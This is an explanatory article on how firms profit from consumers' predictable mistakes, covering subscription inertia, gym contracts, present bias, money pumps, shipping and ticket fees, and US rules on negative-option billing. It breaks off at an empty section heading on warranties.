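# How firms keep profiting from consumer biases in competitive markets

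## What does it mean to exploit a consumer's bias?

Many companies sell by subscription: the customer provides a card number once, and the company charges the card every month until the customer cancels. Somebody who stops watching a streaming service at the end of March but cancels it at the end of November has paid for eight months of service they didn't use. The company was honest about the price, and the customer could have cancelled at any time, but the customer would rather have kept the money. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied ten popular American subscription services and estimated that delays of this kind roughly double the sellers' revenue on average, compared with what they would earn if nothing held the same subscribers back from cancelling.

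Economists study such cases in behavioural industrial organisation, a field that includes how firms respond to customers' predictable mistakes. In this literature, a bias is a mistake that tends to go in one direction, so the errors do not cancel out across buyers and a firm can plan around them. The puzzle is that many firms that exploit biases have plenty of rivals, yet competition does not stop them. The reasons also matter outside economics, because some writers on artificial intelligence expect exploitation to push AI systems with inconsistent preferences towards consistency.

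### Mistakes that cost money

A firm exploits a consumer when it earns money from a mistake that leaves the consumer worse off by their own standards. A family that pays for a streaming service it seldom opens is not being exploited if it likes having something to put on when it rains, because it has made no mistake. Much of the argument over gym memberships and payday loans is about how many customers, like this family, are not making a mistake.

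The mistake also has to harm the consumer. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines a person who thinks that eating an apple will save her life. She would pay ten million dollars for one, but the shop charges her the same price as everybody else, so her error does her no harm. A seller can overcharge her only if she thinks that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it.

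Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, sort consumers' mistakes by what the buyer misjudges. Some people misread the contract itself and choose a bank account as if overdraft charges did not exist. Others read the contract correctly but mispredict their own use of the product. Mobile-phone customers, for example, underestimate how much their calling varies from month to month, so a plan with steep charges for extra minutes looks cheaper to them than it is. Others misunderstand chance, like a patient who hears of one recovery and pays a quack for a worthless treatment. In the simplest models, each of these mistakes amounts to an additional price that buyers ignore when they choose and pay afterwards.

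Firms generally disclose their prices, but Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that buyers often don't understand them. Investors, for instance, seem to understand a mutual fund's entry charge better than its yearly management fee, even though the law requires disclosure.

The ignored price is often that of an add-on. The base good is the product whose price buyers compare, such as a hotel room, and the add-on is the extra they pay for later, such as parking. Laibson gives the example of a printer that sold for $29.99 with the first cartridges included. At ten cents a page, printing the recommended 500 black-and-white pages a month for four years cost about $2,400. Laibson also cites a survey in which 3 per cent of printer buyers said they had known the ink price per page when they bought their printer.

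### Naive and sophisticated consumers

A naive consumer, called "myopic" in some papers, unknowingly overlooks a price or mispredicts their own behaviour. A sophisticated consumer foresees the hidden price or their own future behaviour and plans around it, for example by parking in the next street to avoid a parking fee, or by setting a reminder to cancel before a free trial ends.

Economic models usually assume that naive consumers also fail to ask why an offer looks so good. A more suspicious buyer might reason that anyone selling a printer for thirty dollars must be making money somewhere else. Heidhues and Kőszegi admit that there is little evidence for this assumption, but they find it plausible because a person who misses basic features of a contract is unlikely to work out the seller's strategy. That seems right for most people most of the time, but the models depend heavily on the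 assumption, so it would be good to know how far it holds.

The most studied source of wrong predictions about oneself is present bias: giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, so that plans made today fall apart when the day comes. The standard formula goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968, and O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, use it to separate the effects of the bias from the effects of not knowing about it. Write uₜ for how good or bad period t is to live through. Then a person standing in period t ranks possible futures by

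Uₜ = uₜ + β (δ uₜ₊₁ + δ² uₜ₊₂ + δ³ uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here δ, which is at most 1, represents ordinary impatience and reduces the weight on future payoffs by the same proportion with each further period. β multiplies all future payoffs, however distant. A person with β below 1 is present-biased, while a person with β equal to 1 is only impatient and never changes their mind just because time has passed.

O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. Suppose β is 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. On February 1 both dates lie in the future, so the job weighs 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 if done on April 1 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 if done on April 15, and the person plans to do it on April 1. When April 1 arrives, the seven hours are immediate and count in full. The job now weighs 7 if done that day and still 6.4 if done on April 15,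 so the person puts it off, even though this adds an hour of work. Any β below seven eighths gives the same reversal.

In February, a naive person with present bias sincerely expects to do an unpleasant job on April 1. A sophisticated person with the same degree of present bias (the same β) foresees putting it off when the day comes, and may pay for something that commits them to the plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people are sophisticated. But they also note how often people predict that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today, and conclude that most of us are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

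Sophistication does not always protect people from present bias. When an action has an immediate cost and a delayed benefit, as cancelling a subscription does, even a tiny present bias can do a naive person great harm, because they keep putting the chore off in the belief that they will do it tomorrow. A sophisticated person loses little in that case. But when the reward comes first and the cost later, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that a tiny bias can greatly harm the sophisticated person and does little harm to the naive one. The sophisticated person expects to give in eventually, so they may see little point in holding out now.

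Present bias also makes it harder to say what "worse off by their own standards" means, since the person's standards differ between February and April. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the "long-run perspective", which is what a fully informed person would wish now about all their future behaviour. They concede that such welfare comparisons are problematic in principle. The problem is mostly mild for subscriptions and fees, because few people ever wish they had paid more for the same thing. It is more serious for loans, because the borrower does get the money sooner.

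Inertia is broader than present bias. It means staying with a contract because of inattention or the effort of cancelling, whatever the underlying cause. Einav and colleagues cannot tell from their data how much of the delay comes from forgetting and how much from effort, though they suspect that forgetting accounts for more. The distinction matters for whether to call the practice exploitation of a bias. A customer who has forgotten the charge is making a mistake, unlike one who knows about it and correctly judges that the saving is not worth an hour on the telephone, even if the company deliberately made the call necessary.

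### Incoherent preferences and the money pump

Decision theorists use a narrower meaning, in which exploiting an agent means offering them a series of trades, each acceptable to them, that leaves them with strictly less than they began with. Such a series is called a money pump or a Dutch book, and agents are open to one if their preferences are incoherent. Preferences are coherent if they can be represented as maximising expected utility, which means the agent gives every outcome a value, weights the values by how probable each action makes them, and picks the action with the highest average. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of somebody who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Starting with an apple, they will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for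 a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. They end up with the apple they started with and three pennies less, and nothing in their preferences stops them from making the same trades again.

The fruit trader and the streaming customer lose money for different reasons. The fruit trader's preferences are incoherent, so they can know every price and read every contract and still pay at each step to get something they like better. Pointing out the loss does not help unless they begin to look ahead or change what they prefer. The streaming customer may have coherent preferences. In both April and November, they would rather have the money than a service they do not watch. They keep paying because they have not looked at their bank statement, and they cancel once they see it.

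A consumer with coherent preferences can also lose money because of a false belief. A bank customer who is sure that they will never overdraw can maximise expected utility and still pay overdraft fees all year, because the theory governs how beliefs and values combine but doesn't require the beliefs to be true. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe some markets in which every investor maximises expected utility, but those with wrong beliefs still lose their wealth to those with right ones.

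Present bias belongs partly to each category. The reversal in April is a feature of the preferences themselves, but in Laibson's worked example a monopolist can pump a present-biased consumer only if that consumer is also naive, which means holding a false belief about oneself. A sophisticated consumer with the same preferences anticipates the second trade and loses nothing. Nearly everything that economists have measured in consumer markets involves false beliefs or inattention, whereas the money-pump argument is about the structure of preferences, so a finding about overdraft fees is not automatically evidence about circular tastes.

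### How competition can remove the profit and leave the mistake

A market is more competitive when a firm that raises its price loses more customers to rivals. Under perfect competition, the sellers' products are interchangeable, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals loses all its customers, and price falls to cost. Under imperfect competition, buyers have some attachment to one seller or another, so each firm can charge more than cost, but it still loses customers to rivals if it raises its price. A monopolist loses customers only when they choose not to buy at all.

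Competition can push a good's price down to its cost even when buyers overvalue it. The legal scholar Epstein (2006), in *Behavioral Economics*, considers a good that costs $20 and is worth $20, but that buyers believe is worth $25. Sellers undercut one another until the price is $20. Buyers still overvalue the good, so the remaining harm is that too many people buy it.

Firms compete only on the prices that customers compare. Cutting a hidden fee wins no business, so the fee stays high and firms compete by lowering the visible price instead. Laibson illustrates this with a bank that has no market power. To put figures on it, suppose that an account costs $100 a year to run, that half the customers are naive and run up $60 a year in fees they did not foresee, and that the other half are sophisticated and easily avoid the fees. The average customer then brings in $30 in fees, so competition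 pushes the price of the account down to $70 and the bank makes no profit. Naive customers pay $130 a year in total, and sophisticated ones pay $70. This is called a cross-subsidy, because the fees naive customers pay keep the base price low for sophisticated ones.

Each naive customer pays $60 more than they would have paid had they foreseen the fees. This is exploitation under the definition above, even though shareholders don't get rich from it and a regulator who looked only at the bank's profits would see a healthy market. If every customer were naive, the visible price would fall further, to $40, and everyone would pay $100 in total, just as they would if they all understood the contract. Heidhues and Kőszegi treat that result as a benchmark and list many ways it can fail. In this example, naive customers still fail to foresee the fees whether or not the market comes close to that benchmark.

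### Why economists expected markets to correct mistakes

An older view holds that such exploitation should not last. The following sections test three versions of this view, which differ in what they predict will happen to consumers who make mistakes.

In one form of exploitation, the exploited go broke. Beker (2023), in *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, calls it a long-standing tenet of economics that markets drive out agents who do not decide rationally, and traces the idea to Armen Alchian, Milton Friedman and Paul Cootner in the 1950s and 1960s. Cootner argued that share traders who forecast better than average accumulate wealth at the expense of the rest, so their forecasts increasingly influence the price. Alchian, writing about firms, added that survival depends on beating one's actual rivals, so a poor performer can survive if its rivals are worse. Blume and Easley's survey of the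 later mathematics finds that the argument works in some economies and fails in others. The argument was also originally about firms and investors, who can lose their capital for good, so applying it to a gym member with a monthly salary takes a further step.

Another form of the objection is that people learn. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, recalls that when he and others first reported biases in experiments, he repeatedly heard that people would think harder if the stakes were higher and would get it right with practice. He answers that high stakes and practice tend not to go together. Households buy milk twice a week and become good at it, but they choose a career or a pension plan only a few times in a lifetime. A monthly fee is an awkward case for both sides, because people pay it often enough to learn from it but it may be too small for anyone to notice.

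The last form relies on someone other than the firms already selling a good to correct buyers' mistakes. Epstein allows that buyers might overvalue his $20 good, but argues that the error could not survive for long, because some customer would tell their friends or the seller of a slightly different product would win buyers over by publicizing the mistake. He grants that the firms already selling the good have no reason to correct anyone. Thaler is unpersuaded, and calls the general faith that markets remove error the "invisible handwave". A firm can teach its customers about their mistakes or cater to them, and Thaler thinks catering is almost always more profitable. Economists have since built models of shrouding, the hiding of a price that a firm could reveal at almost no cost, to work out when catering is more profitable. Even a successful correction might change less than it seems to,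 because a customer whom a rival saves from one hidden fee can be just as naive about the next.

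## How do gyms and subscriptions profit from people who misjudge their own future behaviour?

A newcomer to a gym can usually see both the monthly fee and the price of a single visit, but to choose between them they have to predict how often they will go. If they overestimate, the gym can profit from the mistake.

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the records of three health clubs in New England, covering 7,752 members over about three years from April 1997. Staff swiped a member's card at each visit, so the records include both what members paid and how often they went.

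### What the members paid for each visit

The two larger clubs offered three main ways to pay. A monthly contract cost up to $85 a month and renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and ended automatically after a year. A ten-visit pass cost $100. The third club offered similar options at lower prices.

DellaVigna and Malmendier focus on 866 people who began on a monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, these members paid about $75 a month and came 4.3 or 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. With passes they would have paid $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by using passes for the same number of visits. Those who joined early enough for the researchers to follow them for several years lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423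 paid to the club.

These 866 people are only about a ninth of the members. Employers paid part of the fee for many of the others, and the out-of-pocket cost across everyone who started on a monthly contract was about $10.35 a visit. The large overpayment was therefore found among people who paid close to the full price.

Members were also slow to leave. On average, a monthly member's contract ended 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187, and for one in five the gap was at least four months. These figures cover only members who had paid no joining fee, so they had little reason to keep paying in case they wanted to return.

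Monthly members paid more per month than annual members for the freedom to leave at any time. Yet after a little over a year, they were 17 per cent more likely to still be members (roughly 46 per cent, against 40 per cent of those who started on an annual contract). Annual members also overpaid in their first year, at about $15 a visit, but those who rarely came could stop paying without doing anything. Over their whole membership, annual members paid about $1 less than passes would have cost.

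DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall who belonged to a health club or attended one. On average, respondents expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, whereas the New England members went 4.17 times a month. This is weaker evidence than the club records because it compares different people on opposite sides of the country. But the gap is very wide, and attendance in New England was low in almost every group by age, sex and club. When asked to imagine going only five times a month, 30 of the 48 respondents preferred passes to a $70 monthly fee.

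### Were the members making a mistake?

DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several good reasons people might have for overpaying. Some people dislike unpredictable bills, but the sums here are too small for ordinary risk aversion to matter. Others may dislike the bother of buying passes, but that only meant filling in a short form, and avoiding it would have to be worth more than $70 to a member. The only extra benefit of membership was the right to rent an overnight locker, and leaving out the few members who ever rented one does not change the result. Membership may also make people feel virtuous, but an annual contract should do this at least as well, and yet annual members were quicker to leave.

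Forgetting could explain why members cancelled late, but not why they overpaid while they were still attending. People who know they forget things should also be wary of a contract that renews automatically, yet about nine in ten members chose one.

Pressure from sales staff may also explain why some gym members overpay. One health insurer told its customers in writing that they could choose either a discounted membership or visits at $6 each. Those who took a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit in the first six months, so ignorance of the alternative can't fully explain their choice. A salesperson at the front desk may still have persuaded them. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that persuasion could explain most of their findings, but not the inflated forecasts of gym attendance that people gave in a mall survey.

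The most interesting rational explanation is commitment. A member with present bias, who gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, may know they will be reluctant to exercise when the day comes. A flat fee makes each visit free on the day, so they go more often than they would with a pass, and that could make $17 a visit worth paying.

Long delays in cancelling suggest that members misjudge their own future behaviour. Suppose that cancelling takes $15 worth of effort, each day of delay wastes $1, and a member multiplies all future costs by 0.7. Cancelling today counts as $15, while cancelling tomorrow counts as 0.7 × $16 = $11.20, so a naive member plans to cancel tomorrow, then makes the same decision again the next day. A sophisticated member knows they will be just as reluctant tomorrow. They would not let the delay reach a week, because that would count as 0.7 × $22 = $15.40,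 which is worse than cancelling now.

In DellaVigna and Malmendier's fuller calculation, the effort of cancelling varies a little from day to day, so even a naive member eventually cancels on an easy day. If naive members multiply future costs by 0.7, they take a little over 60 days to cancel, about as long as real members did. Sophisticated members take less than 15 days even if they multiply future costs by only 0.5. The close match for naive members depends on assuming that the effort varies only a little. If it varied much more, an easy day would come sooner and the predicted delay would be too short.

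DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that members were probably overconfident about either their self-control or how efficiently they would get things done. Either way, they were naive in the sense used here. Members who paid more per visit also tended to wait longer before cancelling, as one would expect if the same overconfidence caused both, but the correlation was only about 0.19.

The clubs did not track visits by people who used passes, so the data exclude anyone who correctly predicted that they would seldom go and bought a pass. The study gives good evidence that most full-price monthly members chose badly, but it cannot show what share of all gym-goers did.

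### The contract a gym would design

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self Control*, had already worked out what contract a profit-seeking firm would offer such customers. In their model, the gym charges a two-part tariff, meaning a flat fee L plus a price p per visit, and each visit costs the gym a. The customer first decides whether to sign. Later, on each possible day, they learn how much effort, c, a visit would take and decide whether to go. If they go, they bear the effort and pay p at once, and receive a health benefit b afterwards.

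As before, δ stands for ordinary impatience and β for present bias. The model adds β̂, which is what the person believes their β will be. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, while a fully naive one has β̂ = 1. Three thresholds follow:

- When signing, the customer wants to go whenever c is below δb − p.
- They expect to go whenever c is below β̂δb − p.
- When the day comes, they go only if c is below βδb − p.

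The customer will sign at any flat fee up to what the membership seems worth to them at that moment. The gym therefore chooses p to maximise this apparent value plus whatever it earns or loses on the visits that actually happen. Write F(x) for the probability that the effort is below x, and f(x) for the density of effort levels at x. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives

p − a = −(1 − β̂)δb × f(β̂δb − p) / f(βδb − p) − [F(β̂δb − p) − F(βδb − p)] / f(βδb − p)

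For a customer without present bias, both terms on the right are zero and the gym prices each visit at cost. For anyone else, it prices visits below cost. The term containing 1 − β̂ comes from the demand for commitment. Customers who expect to be lazy will pay a higher flat fee for cheap visits that get them to go. This term is zero for a fully naive customer, who sees no need for help. The term in square brackets comes from overconfidence. It is the gap between the visits a customer expects to make and the visits they do make, and it is zero for a sophisticated customer.

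A hypothetical example shows how the gym gains from overconfidence. Suppose a member could go 20 days a month, each visit brings $20 of later benefit and costs the gym $6, and the effort of going on any day is equivalent to losing between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely. Suppose also that β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. If the gym charges $6 a visit, a naive member expects to go 7 times a month but will go only 4 times. If the gym then cuts the visit price by $1, the member expects to gain about $7 a month, so the gym can raise the flat fee by that much while losing only about $4 in visit charges.

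Cutting the per-visit price also brings in extra visits on which the gym loses money, so it eventually stops cutting. With these figures, it stops when visits are free. The member now expects 10 visits and makes 7. The gym can raise the flat fee from $49 to $100 a month, and it keeps $58 after covering the cost of the visits, up from $49.

A sophisticated member would also get free visits, but as a way to commit to going. They would like to go 7 times a month and know that at $6 a visit they would manage only 4. With free visits they go 7 times, which is worth $91 to them after subtracting the effort, so they will pay at most that much. The naive member pays $100 for the same 7 visits and loses $9 a month. DellaVigna and Malmendier prove more generally that, in their model, present bias harms customers only if they are naive about it.

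Competition changes the flat fee, and so how much the gym keeps, but not the visit price. With or without rivals, a gym does best with the visit price that creates the largest gap between what customers think the contract is worth and what it costs the gym to provide. Suppose that the gym also has overheads of $30 a month per member and that rivals force it to charge no more than its costs. If visits are free, the flat fee must be $72, to cover the overheads and 7 visits that cost the gym $6 each. A rival that charges members $6 a visit can set its flat fee at $30. The naive customer values the free-visit contract at $100 and the rival's at $49 after visit charges. They therefore expect to gain $28 from the first and only $19 from the second, so they choose the gym with free visits over the one that prices visits at cost.

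In this example, competition also removes the naive member's $9 loss, because the member now pays $72 for a membership worth $91. This result depends on effort being evenly spread, which makes free visits the right price for both kinds of member. If effort follows another pattern, naive members can face the wrong visit price even though the gym makes no profit.

When a product's benefits come first and its drawbacks later, the seller reverses the gym's pricing. It charges more for each use than that use costs to provide, and lowers the flat fee to attract customers. A credit card with no annual fee and a high interest rate fits this pattern.

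The model also explains automatic renewal. Naive customers expect to cancel promptly, so a contract that takes some effort to cancel looks no worse to them when they sign, and the firm collects fees while they put off cancelling. Of 97 health clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that charged the member's card or bank account automatically and had no fee per visit. The model predicts this, but free visits would also make sense for a club with plenty of spare room, where one more visitor costs almost nothing.

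### What happens when a payment card is replaced

The gym records end in early 2001. Einav and colleagues studied much larger businesses, using transactions from an American payment card network between 2017 and 2021. They looked at what happens when a customer's card expires or goes missing. A subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing, but after a card change it usually ends unless they give the service the new card's details. The card's expiry date has nothing to do with whether they still enjoy the service, so a jump in cancellations at that point suggests that many people had been staying only by default.

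The researchers followed about 635,000 subscriptions on cards that changed 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up. In an ordinary month, the ten services lost an average of about 2 per cent of their original subscribers. Around the card change, they lost about 8 per cent a month for two months. Most people probably had not just moved their subscriptions to another card, since spending on groceries and petrol with the new card returned fully to its old level.

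To estimate what this is worth to the sellers, Einav and colleagues assume that a subscriber's monthly benefit from the service, minus its price, drifts over time:

vₜ = ρvₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ρ determines how long the subscriber's liking for the service lasts, and ε is a random shock. People sign up when v is above zero and would ideally cancel once it falls below zero.

In the inattention model, subscribers consider whether to cancel with probability λ in an ordinary month, but always do so when their card changes. The average estimate of λ is 0.18, so a typical subscriber reconsiders about twice a year. In the switching-cost model, subscribers are always attentive but incur a cost κ to cancel, so they stay until v falls below −κ. In the month when their card changes, they incur the same cost to renew rather than to cancel.

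In the inattention model, inertia raises revenue by 87 per cent on average, compared with a world in which subscribers cancel as soon as they stop valuing the service. In the switching-cost model, it raises revenue by 120 per cent on average, compared with subscriptions that end each month unless the customer renews. The effect varies by service. In the inattention model, inertia adds 14 per cent to one service's revenue and 230 per cent to that of another, whose customers stay for 14.2 months on average instead of 3.9. Inertia was also stronger among the few cardholders who had taken cash advances on their cards, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

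Both models take the people who signed up as given, and assume that they did not consider their future inertia when they joined. The simulations also treat everyone who leaves as gone for good, although about a fifth of those who stopped paying for two months or more came back during the study. The doubling therefore estimates how much more a seller collects from people who have already joined. A seller that gave up automatic renewal might lose much less, because the change might also affect who joins.

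### Readers who expected to forget

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested how automatic renewal affects the decision to join. In 2018 they ran an experiment with a large European newspaper on about 1.4 million readers who had reached its limit on free online reading. The newspaper offered each reader a two- or four-week trial subscription, either free or for €0.99. For some readers, chosen at random, the trial turned into a paid subscription unless they cancelled, while for others it ended by itself. Everyone had to enter payment details to take the trial, except for one group that was affected by a technical error and that the researchers left out of the main analysis. After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month from then on.

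Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35 per cent. It reduced the number who subscribed at any time from the offer until 20 months after the trial by 23 per cent. If readers had ignored their future inertia, or had been sure they would cancel in time, the two kinds of trial should have been equally popular.

Many of those who did accept automatic renewal behaved like the gym members. For several months after the trial, readers in the automatic-renewal groups were subscribed for 20 to 38 per cent more days than readers in the other groups. Few of the extra subscribers read much. In a small subsample, only about half of those who had stayed on through automatic renewal visited the website at all in the two weeks after the trial, compared with 91 per cent of those who had actively chosen to continue. After about a year, the automatic-renewal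 groups had fallen behind in days subscribed too.

The newspaper earned about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw an offer under automatic renewal, an increase of less than a tenth on average revenue of roughly 29 cents. By month 16, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Miller and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that 46 per cent of people were inert, with an 85 per cent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer wanted. Only about 8 per cent of the inert people were naive about their inertia. That figure deserves caution because the main model treats everyone as either fully naive or fully sophisticated, so it excludes people who know they are forgetful but underestimate how forgetful. In an alternative version in the appendix, people can partly underestimate a cancellation cost that varies over time, and the estimated share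 who do so is 77 per cent, with a confidence interval from 13 to 80 per cent. It seems safe to say that many readers foresaw that they might fail to cancel, but how accurately they judged that risk is much less clear.

Some readers may also have turned the offer down because they resented it. Automatic renewal seems to have put off some readers who would otherwise have become loyal subscribers, even though both groups could buy the same contracts after the trial. Miller and colleagues call this resentment "spite" and estimate that it was worth only about three cents a month to the average reader.

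### How both results can be true

The studies of gyms and payment cards begin with people who have already signed up, so they include naive people but leave out anyone who foresaw the trouble and stayed away. In the newspaper experiment, naive people were up to five times as common among those who took the automatic-renewal trial as in the population. A firm that looks only at its existing customers can therefore see a lot of inertia and greatly overestimate how profitable automatic renewal is. Miller and colleagues found that automatic renewal made readers who had taken a trial about thirteen times as likely to become paying subscribers for at least a month. But it reduced the number of subscribers across all the readers who saw an offer.

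The experiment also changes how much of the doubled revenue counts as exploitation. Some sophisticated people subscribe knowing that they will probably cancel late, because they want the service enough to accept a few wasted payments. They still disappear from the records when their cards expire, and Einav and colleagues count their late payments as revenue from inertia. But these subscribers made no mistake when they signed up, any more than somebody who buys a large carton of milk knowing that some of it will go sour. Neither their study nor the gym study shows how many customers are like this.

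The newspaper's numbers don't apply to every subscription, though. Its readers were deciding about a trial that led to a fairly expensive contract, and they had alternatives, such as a €2 day pass. Someone who wants a particular streaming service may find that it comes only with automatic renewal, so even if they foresee that they will forget to cancel, they have no better contract to choose.

### What the law requires

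Regulators call these contracts "negative options", a term for any sale in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, adopted a "click to cancel" rule that required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 on procedural grounds. The decision restored a much narrower rule from 1973 (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*). It covers only plans like traditional book clubs, which announce each selection in advance and send it unless the member declines.

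The FTC restarted its rulemaking on negative options in March 2026 by asking for public comments. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the agency published no draft rule and asked whether a new rule was necessary. The request did not change any company's duties, and ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) predicted that an amended rule was probably years away.

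The FTC can still sue individual companies under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to get a customer's informed consent before charging them and to offer a simple way to stop the charges. It sued Amazon under this law, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime membership without their consent and made it hard to leave. In September 2025 Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty. It also agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

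Some local governments have gone further than the federal government. New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on October 1, 2026 (TechSpot, *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect*, 2026).

Making cancellation easier helps people who have decided to leave, but does little for those who have forgotten that they are paying. A regulator could help both groups by requiring sellers to ask customers periodically whether they want to continue, and to end the subscription if they do not answer. When Einav and colleagues simulated this rule with a question every six months, it removed 45 per cent of the extra revenue from inertia in the inattention model and 48 per cent in the switching-cost model. Asking every month would remove all of it, but people who want to keep a service would have to renew it twelve times a year, which Einav and colleagues doubt would be worth the trouble.

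## How much do hidden fees and extended warranties earn from mistakes?

Mistakes about fees and warranties are easier to measure than those of gym members and newspaper readers, who had to predict their own behaviour. Someone buying a concert ticket only has to add a fee to a price, and someone considering a warranty only needs a rough idea of how often televisions break, so researchers can change what buyers see, or tell them the right number, and watch what happens to sales.

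### Shipping charges on eBay

The winner of an eBay auction pays the winning bid plus the seller's shipping charge. A bidder who will spend at most $20 on a video game should stop at $18 if shipping costs $2 and at $14 if it costs $6. If all bidders subtract shipping this way, a higher shipping charge lowers the winning bid by the same amount and the seller gains nothing. If they all ignore shipping, the winning bid stays the same and the seller keeps the whole increase. The share of the increase that the seller keeps therefore measures how much of it bidders overlook.

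For *plus shipping and handling*, Hossain and Morgan (2006) sold matched pairs of music CDs and Xbox games in 80 eBay auctions, half for CDs and half for games. They varied how they split a fixed minimum total between the opening bid and the shipping charge. An $8 minimum, for instance, could be a $6 opening bid with $2 shipping or a $2 opening bid with $6 shipping. An earlier version of the paper, *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, describes the design.

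Hossain and Morgan found that auctions with a low opening bid and a high shipping charge generally attracted more bidders and earned more. The exception was CDs with an $8 minimum, over half their retail price, for which they found no systematic difference in revenue. Bidders apparently overlooked part of the shipping charge in most of the auctions, but little or none of it for those CDs. The sample of 80 auctions is too small to estimate precisely what share of the charge bidders overlooked.

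The low opening bid might also have raised revenue just by attracting more bidders. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied the size of the shipping charge and how openly the seller disclosed it. Raising a hidden charge increased revenue, and changes in the number of bidders did not explain the results. Sellers with low charges did better by disclosing them, perhaps because bidders who weren't shown the charge assumed it was higher.

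Bidders may instead see both prices but keep them in separate mental budgets. If so, the split should affect revenue even when both prices are easy to see. An earlier working paper with the same main title, *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, tested this and found that the effect on revenue disappeared once the seller stated the prices explicitly. This result fits inattention better than separate budgets.

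### Ticket fees at StubHub

StubHub is an American website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports matches. In 2015 its fee was about 15 per cent of the seller's price, and for some time it had included this fee in every price it displayed. That August it showed half of its American visitors, chosen at random, prices without the fee until they had picked a ticket and reached the checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results for several million visitors over about ten days in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

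StubHub visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21 per cent more on average than those who saw it upfront. They were 14.1 per cent more likely to buy, and those who bought spent 5.4 per cent more, on slightly fewer but better seats. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 per cent of the extra revenue to people choosing more expensive tickets. StubHub then began showing the fee late across its whole site.

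The experiment cannot show what share of the fee buyers overlooked, because it never changed the total price and so did not measure how strongly purchases respond to it. Somebody who ignores a $15 fee on a $100 ticket behaves as if the total price were 13 per cent lower. If a 1 per cent price cut raises ticket purchases by about 1.1 per cent, the 14.1 per cent increase means that buyers overlooked the entire fee. If purchases respond twice as strongly, buyers overlooked about half of it.

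The click records are better evidence of mistakes. Visitors in the late-fee group were 19 per cent more likely to select a ticket, and the tickets they selected were 19 per cent more expensive, a difference at least as large as the fee. This suggests that many people overlooked most or all of the fee while they were choosing. Seeing the fee at checkout seems to have corrected some of these mistakes. Of those who selected a ticket, only 18.5 per cent of the late-fee group went on to buy, compared with 33.4 per cent of the group shown the total from the start. Among buyers, the difference in ticket prices narrowed to 6.6 per cent.

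Buyers who paid the fee at checkout knew what they were paying, and may have been sensible not to restart their search to save a few dollars. This explains why they completed the purchase, but not why they first picked a more expensive ticket. Price discrimination, which means charging more to customers who are willing to pay more, can't explain the difference either, because both groups faced the same tickets at the same total prices.

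The extra revenue still overstates how much buyers lost. Suppose a seat is worth $105 to somebody who picks it at $100 and ends up paying $115. StubHub and the seller gain a $115 sale they would not have made if the fee had been shown upfront, but the buyer is only $10 worse off. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from other ticket sites. Ticketmaster was among those that added fees late, so people who saw StubHub's full prices may have gone to a rival that looked cheaper.

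Familiarity with the site helped only a little. Among visitors with at least ten recorded visits, revealing fees late still raised spending by 15 per cent. They may have known that a fee was coming without working out how much it added to each price, though frequent visitors probably differ from newcomers in other ways too.

StubHub had run a smaller test in 2012, when it normally showed fees late in the purchase. It included the fee in the displayed price for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and visitors were about 12 per cent less likely to buy tickets to those matches. The margin of error was wide enough that the difference could be due to chance, but the test avoided one weakness of the larger experiment, in which visitors who saw fees late could have bought up good seats before the other group got to them.

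Fees revealed at checkout do not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and others of more than 34,000 online customers of a German cinema. The cinema hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began a purchase when the surcharge was hidden, but more also dropped out when they saw it, and the two effects cancelled out. A cinema customer has usually settled on a film and can easily judge whether it is worth the new price, while a StubHub buyer who wants to reconsider has to compare many seats again with the fee added to each.

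### What a warranty is worth

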